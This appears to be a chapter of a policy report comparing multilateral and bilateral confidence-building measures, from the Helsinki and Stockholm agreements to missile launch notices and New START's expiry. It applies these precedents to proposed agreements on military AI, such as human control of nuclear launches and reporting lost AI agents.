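Supporters of multilateral measures want as many states as possible to join, because one nuclear power's experts could inspect every computer in another's warning centre and still learn nothing about a third. Their best precedent comes from Europe, where between 1975 and 1992 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and some thirty other states agreed on common rules for military exercises and eventually let each other's officers in to check compliance.

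### Europe's rules for military exercises

An army massing for an invasion looks much like an army on exercise, and in Cold War Europe both blocs held huge exercises near the border between them. The 35 governments that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 (the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania) made a modest attempt to help neighbours distinguish exercises from invasion preparations by promising 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was optional, and on Soviet territory the rule applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference*.

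The same governments opened a second round of talks in Stockholm in January 1984. They spent the first eighteen months arguing about what the talks were for, because the Soviet bloc wanted declarations and NATO wanted concrete duties. The document they adopted in September 1986 covered Europe as far as the Urals and roughly halved the threshold. It also banned exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless the host had announced them the year before, and required two years' notice for those of more than 75,000.

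The inspections were the main novelty. A government that doubted a neighbour's compliance could ask to inspect a specific area. The host had 24 hours to reply and 36 hours to let in up to four inspectors, who could inspect the area by land or air for two days. It could keep them out of bases and other sensitive sites, but it couldn't refuse the inspection or delay it by disputing the reasons. Delegates spent many hours making sure that inspectors flying over the Soviet Union would go where they wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, but the text didn't stop a friendly government from using up one of the three.

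Two later agreements went further. The Vienna Document of 1990, last revised in 2011, added a yearly exchange of data about armed forces. It also gave states 48 hours to answer a question about unusual military activity, and each state was to name a contact point for hazardous incidents. The Open Skies Treaty let its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft.

| Agreement | Members | What a state had to announce | Notice | Who could come and look |
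|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | 35 | Manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Observers, if the host chose to invite them |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 35 | Exercises of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Observers from every member at 17,000 troops, and up to three inspections a year |
| Vienna Document, 1990 (thresholds since 1992) | 57 today | Exercises of 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | Observers at 13,000 troops, three inspections a year, and visits to check the data on forces |
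| Open Skies Treaty, signed 1992, in force 2002 | 34 at its peak | Nothing | 72 hours, from the state that wants to fly | Observation flights over any part of a member's territory |

### Why Moscow let the inspectors in

For decades Soviet governments had treated on-site inspection as licensed spying, but that changed within nine months. In January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to postpone the question of naval exercises, which had blocked the talks. His negotiators then accepted yearly calendars of exercises. Finally, he sent the chief of the general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept aerial inspection, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

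Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the chief delegate in Stockholm, Oleg Grinevsky, had pushed the decision through against opposition from the KGB and the military. Gorbachev wanted calmer relations with the West so that he could spend less on defence, and the Chernobyl disaster that April had made official secrecy look worse. Thirty-five governments negotiated for more than two and a half years, but the result depended on Moscow changing its mind, and the size of the conference probably had little to do with that.

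The 35 states in the talks also did not all bargain independently. The sixteen NATO members mostly bargained as a unit, as did the seven Warsaw Pact members, and the other twelve states were neutral or non-aligned. No alliance could negotiate on behalf of China, India and Pakistan in talks on military AI.

Still, the Stockholm Document achieved something the superpowers had not managed in bilateral talks. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that year, judged that no state could now mass its forces without having to account for them promptly and admit inspectors. It called surprise attack a remote but still significant risk, which the new rules would reduce. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*, a Western diplomat had predicted that the Soviet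 turnaround could have "heavy implications" for other disarmament talks. In December 1987, Moscow accepted much closer inspection in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The multilateral agreement may have made this bilateral one easier to reach.

### How the European rules decayed

The Stockholm Document made a sensible exception for exercises that a state held without warning its own troops. The state had to notify the others only when the exercise began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. A general can't test whether his troops are ready for a sudden order if he has to announce the order six weeks ahead. The Vienna Document kept the exception.

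From 2013 Russia used it heavily. In late February 2014 Russia ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops while its soldiers were seizing Crimea. Ukraine invited foreign observers under the Vienna Document, but armed men at the edge of Crimea turned them back. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their exercise Zapad, 300 below the number that would have obliged them to invite observers from every member. NATO thought many more troops took part.

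Next, the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, after accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's border. Russia left in December 2021. The other 32 members can still fly over each other, which supports the argument that a large agreement survives a defection. But the flights had mainly served to watch American and Russian forces.

In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia why it had massed troops on the border. Russia gave no explanation, stayed away from the meeting that followed, and invaded on 24 February. A year later it stopped sending data on its forces. Since CBMs are not meant to stop a deliberate war, the invasion is weak evidence against them. Western governments had watched the build-up by satellite and knew roughly what was coming. Russia's refusal to answer was itself a warning, since a government planning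 only an exercise would have lost little by saying so.

Russia's conduct before the invasion is a worse precedent for AI. For years it undermined the Vienna Document without openly breaking most of its rules, by using an exception that every army wanted. Any multilateral agreement on AI agents would need a similar exception for secret operations, which would cover most of what a cyber command does. Governments also failed to modernise the Vienna Document after 2011, because changes required consensus and Russia did not want stricter rules. An agreement on AI would need revision far more often than one on tanks.

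### Missile launches

Radar crews can mistake a test missile for an attack, so warnings before tests are useful to everyone. Most nuclear powers now give such warnings to at least one other country, but no single agreement covers all the nuclear powers.

| Arrangement | Nuclear powers in it | What they announce |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement, 1988 | United States, Russia | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, at least 24 hours ahead |
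| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, India | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets |
| India–Pakistan agreement, 2005 | India, Pakistan | Flight tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, at least three days ahead |
| Russia–China agreement, 2009 | Russia, China | Certain launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets |

The separate agreements let each pair of countries settle its own problem. For example, India and Pakistan agreed not to launch test missiles from within 40 kilometres of their border or let them land within 75 kilometres of it, a rule that would be irrelevant to the United States and Russia.

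The piecemeal approach also left large gaps. The five nuclear powers in the Hague Code account for 10 of the 36 possible pairs, and the India–Pakistan and Russia–China agreements add one each, so only 12 pairs have any standing promise to give warning of missile launches. The US–China and China–India pairs are not among them. China has rejected calls to sign anything new, but it voluntarily warned the United States and others before its missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

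A deal between two nuclear powers can also fail to cover a launch by another country. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off Norway's coast. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but Russian officials had not passed the message to the radar crews. A named contact point would help prevent this, provided the contact knew which officers to call.

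The US–Soviet agreement of 1988 on launch notices has outlasted the invasion of Ukraine and the end of New START, while the Vienna Document has largely stopped working for Russia. The two differ as much in content as in membership, so the comparison doesn't show that bilateral agreements last longer. A launch notice requires no inspectors and reveals very little, because the other side's satellites would see the launch anyway. The multilateral Hague Code calls for similar notices, but Russia suspended its own in 2008, complaining that the United States wasn't sending any. That dispute was between two members, so it could have happened under a bilateral agreement too.

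### What the numbers do to an agreement

Reaching 36 separate agreements would be absurd, and one common text looks far more efficient. But every signatory has to accept it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each government has an 80 percent chance of accepting a given proposal and decides independently. Two governments both accept it 64 percent of the time. For nine the figure is

0.8⁹ ≈ 13 percent

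and for 35, the number at Stockholm, it would be about 1 in 2,500. Stockholm succeeded because its members did not decide independently. Once the two alliances had settled, most of the rest followed. The nuclear powers don't decide independently either, since India would be more willing to sign if China did, so 13 percent is too gloomy. It would be much too hopeful for a proposal that one of them is determined to block.

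A common text also tends to be only as strict as its least willing member will accept. For example, three states might negotiate how quickly each must report that it has lost control of an AI agent. The shortest limit A would accept is one hour, B's is six hours, and C's is three days. A and B alone could agree on six hours. If C joins, the limit becomes three days for everyone. C's membership still has some value, because without it C would have no duty to report at all.

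### When a step towards one rival alarms another

Agreements between two nuclear powers can make a third less safe. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators considered removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe while letting Moscow keep 100 warheads on such missiles in Soviet Asia. Japan and China objected, and in July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give those up too. The treaty still left China free to build the same kind of missile, which it did in large numbers. When the United States withdrew in 2019, it mainly blamed Russian cheating, but officials also complained that the treaty restricted the United States and not China.

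The same problem could arise with military AI. If the United States promised Russia not to use AI to hunt submarines in the Barents Sea, and then moved the sensors to the Pacific, Russia would feel safer but China would not.

A step can also alarm two rivals at once. In May 2026, a week after hosting Trump in Beijing, Xi joined Putin in condemning the Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US* (2026). If the shield leads China to build more missiles, India will have to consider how to respond, and Pakistan will compare its forces with India's. In December 2024 a senior American official said that Pakistan was developing missiles that could eventually reach the United States, so a Pakistani buildup could in turn threaten the United States.

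These chains matter much less when states only share information. India notifies Pakistan before it tests long-range ballistic missiles that it built mainly to deter China. The notice makes Pakistan less likely to misread the test and does not weaken India's ability to deter China, whereas a promise to keep such missiles in storage would.

### The end of New START and the Shenzhen summit

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, until it expired on 5 February 2026 (Kimball 2026, *On Nuclear Disarmament*). Putin had offered to keep to these limits for another year, but his offer did not cover inspections and data exchanges, according to *What comes after New START?* from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired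 he called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. His officials want a new agreement to include China.

China refuses to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons. It has about 600 warheads, against 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one, according to the Polish site Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*. A freeze would preserve that ratio, and the other two would have to scrap roughly 85 percent of their weapons to come down to China's level. Beijing says they should make deep cuts first. Washington gave up a weak arrangement with Russia by insisting that China join. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that a multilateral limit on nuclear weapons would have no precedent and calls it impractical under today's conditions.

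Russia is hard to bring into an AI agreement for other reasons. Washington asked all five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to promise human control, but talks among the five had not begun by November 2024 because of the conflict over Ukraine, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. Moscow has repeatedly suggested that the world will need agreements limiting AI at some point, while opposing binding rules at the UN. In GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, Alex Brideau, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, suggested that Russia might not want to automate anything and might instead be holding the promise back as one item in a larger negotiation with Washington. If so, a text that needed Russia's signature would have to wait for progress on subjects unrelated to AI.

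On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first summit between the leaders of the three countries. They talked for a little over an hour. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points. Three concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders state that a nuclear war must never be fought and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. The five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

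Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism among the three powers, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into major conflict. The crisis mechanism was the most promising idea raised at the summit, because China has far fewer crisis arrangements with either country than they have with each other. But the declaration doesn't include the mechanism, limit any weapons or mention AI. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, relaying the South China Morning Post, had reported that the three were seeking an agreement on human control of nuclear decisions. If that report is right, they failed to agree on a statement that each had already endorsed in some form on its own.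 Only the American and Chinese leaders reached an understanding on AI, and it was separate from the declaration.

The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China could sign a common agreement on launch notices, and that China could open a round-the-clock centre like the American and Russian ones. On 11 September 2001, American officials used their centre to reassure the Kremlin that US forces' defensive posture was not aimed at Russia. Britain and France could take part too, since they already give launch notices under the Hague Code, and their participation might make it easier for China to join.

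A three-way line would need to allow some private messages between two states. If B asks A about a slow link to B's own missiles and C reads the message, B has revealed a weakness to C. The three centres could use the same equipment and message formats but send most messages to only one recipient.

### Which AI measures need two states and which need more

| Measure | Who has to take part | What a state outside can do |
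|---|---|---|
| A human orders any nuclear launch | One state is enough to make its own forces safer | Automate its own weapons, which endangers others but gives them no reason to copy it |
| Signals and safe distances for uncrewed ships | The two navies that meet | Confuse encounters if its craft use different signals |
| A line for AI incidents | Two, if one of them owns the agent | Stay silent about an agent of its own |
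| Keeping AI agents out of nuclear command networks | Two, though each new member helps | Intrude, and let others take the blame |
| A directory of contact points | As many states as possible | Leave its victims with nobody to ask |
| Limits on AI that finds targets or tracks submarines | Every rival that a member fears | Gain an advantage over the members |

A promise about launch decisions is the easiest to extend to more nuclear powers, provided that it covers only those decisions. A former White House official told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people "garble" the American position into a ban on all AI in nuclear command, and that AI will be hugely useful for early warning. A text that kept AI out of the whole system would lose the support of the United States, and probably of other nuclear powers.

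A pact to keep AI agents out of command networks can help two states, A and B, even if no others join and B can't tell whose intruder it has found. Suppose that out of every ten intruders in B's networks, five would come from A and five from elsewhere. If the pact removes four of A's five, one intruder in six comes from A instead of one in two, so B has less reason to blame A when it finds one. This works only if B has grounds to believe that A is complying. The pact also gives a third state an opening to frame A, and A's one remaining agent is more likely to be there on purpose.

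The number of participants matters most for the directory. If twenty military cyber commands could have sent the intruder and twelve have joined, B has at best a 60 percent chance of reaching the owner. The real chance is probably lower, because careful governments would join first and careless ones lose more agents. The directory would still be useful if any one government stayed out, so governments could start one without waiting for Russia or North Korea.

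Limits on useful military AI, by contrast, need nearly all the nuclear powers to take part. Pakistan might accept a limit if India did, but India would want China included, China would want the United States, and the United States would want Russia, which has asked in the past for Britain and France to be counted. A proposal for two states would then have to cover seven, leaving out only North Korea and Israel. It took more than 25 years to assemble the 12 pairs of states that exchange launch notices.

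States can combine multilateral and bilateral reporting duties. The Vienna Document encouraged neighbours to add stricter measures, and some pairs, such as Hungary and Ukraine, agreed to extra inspections of each other. The nuclear powers could do the same for reporting lost AI agents. All of them might accept a common form and C's three-day limit, while A and B promised to report to each other within six hours. In the crisis between A and B, this would have given B's officers someone to ask in every capital, but they would still have had to handle the first ten minutes alone.
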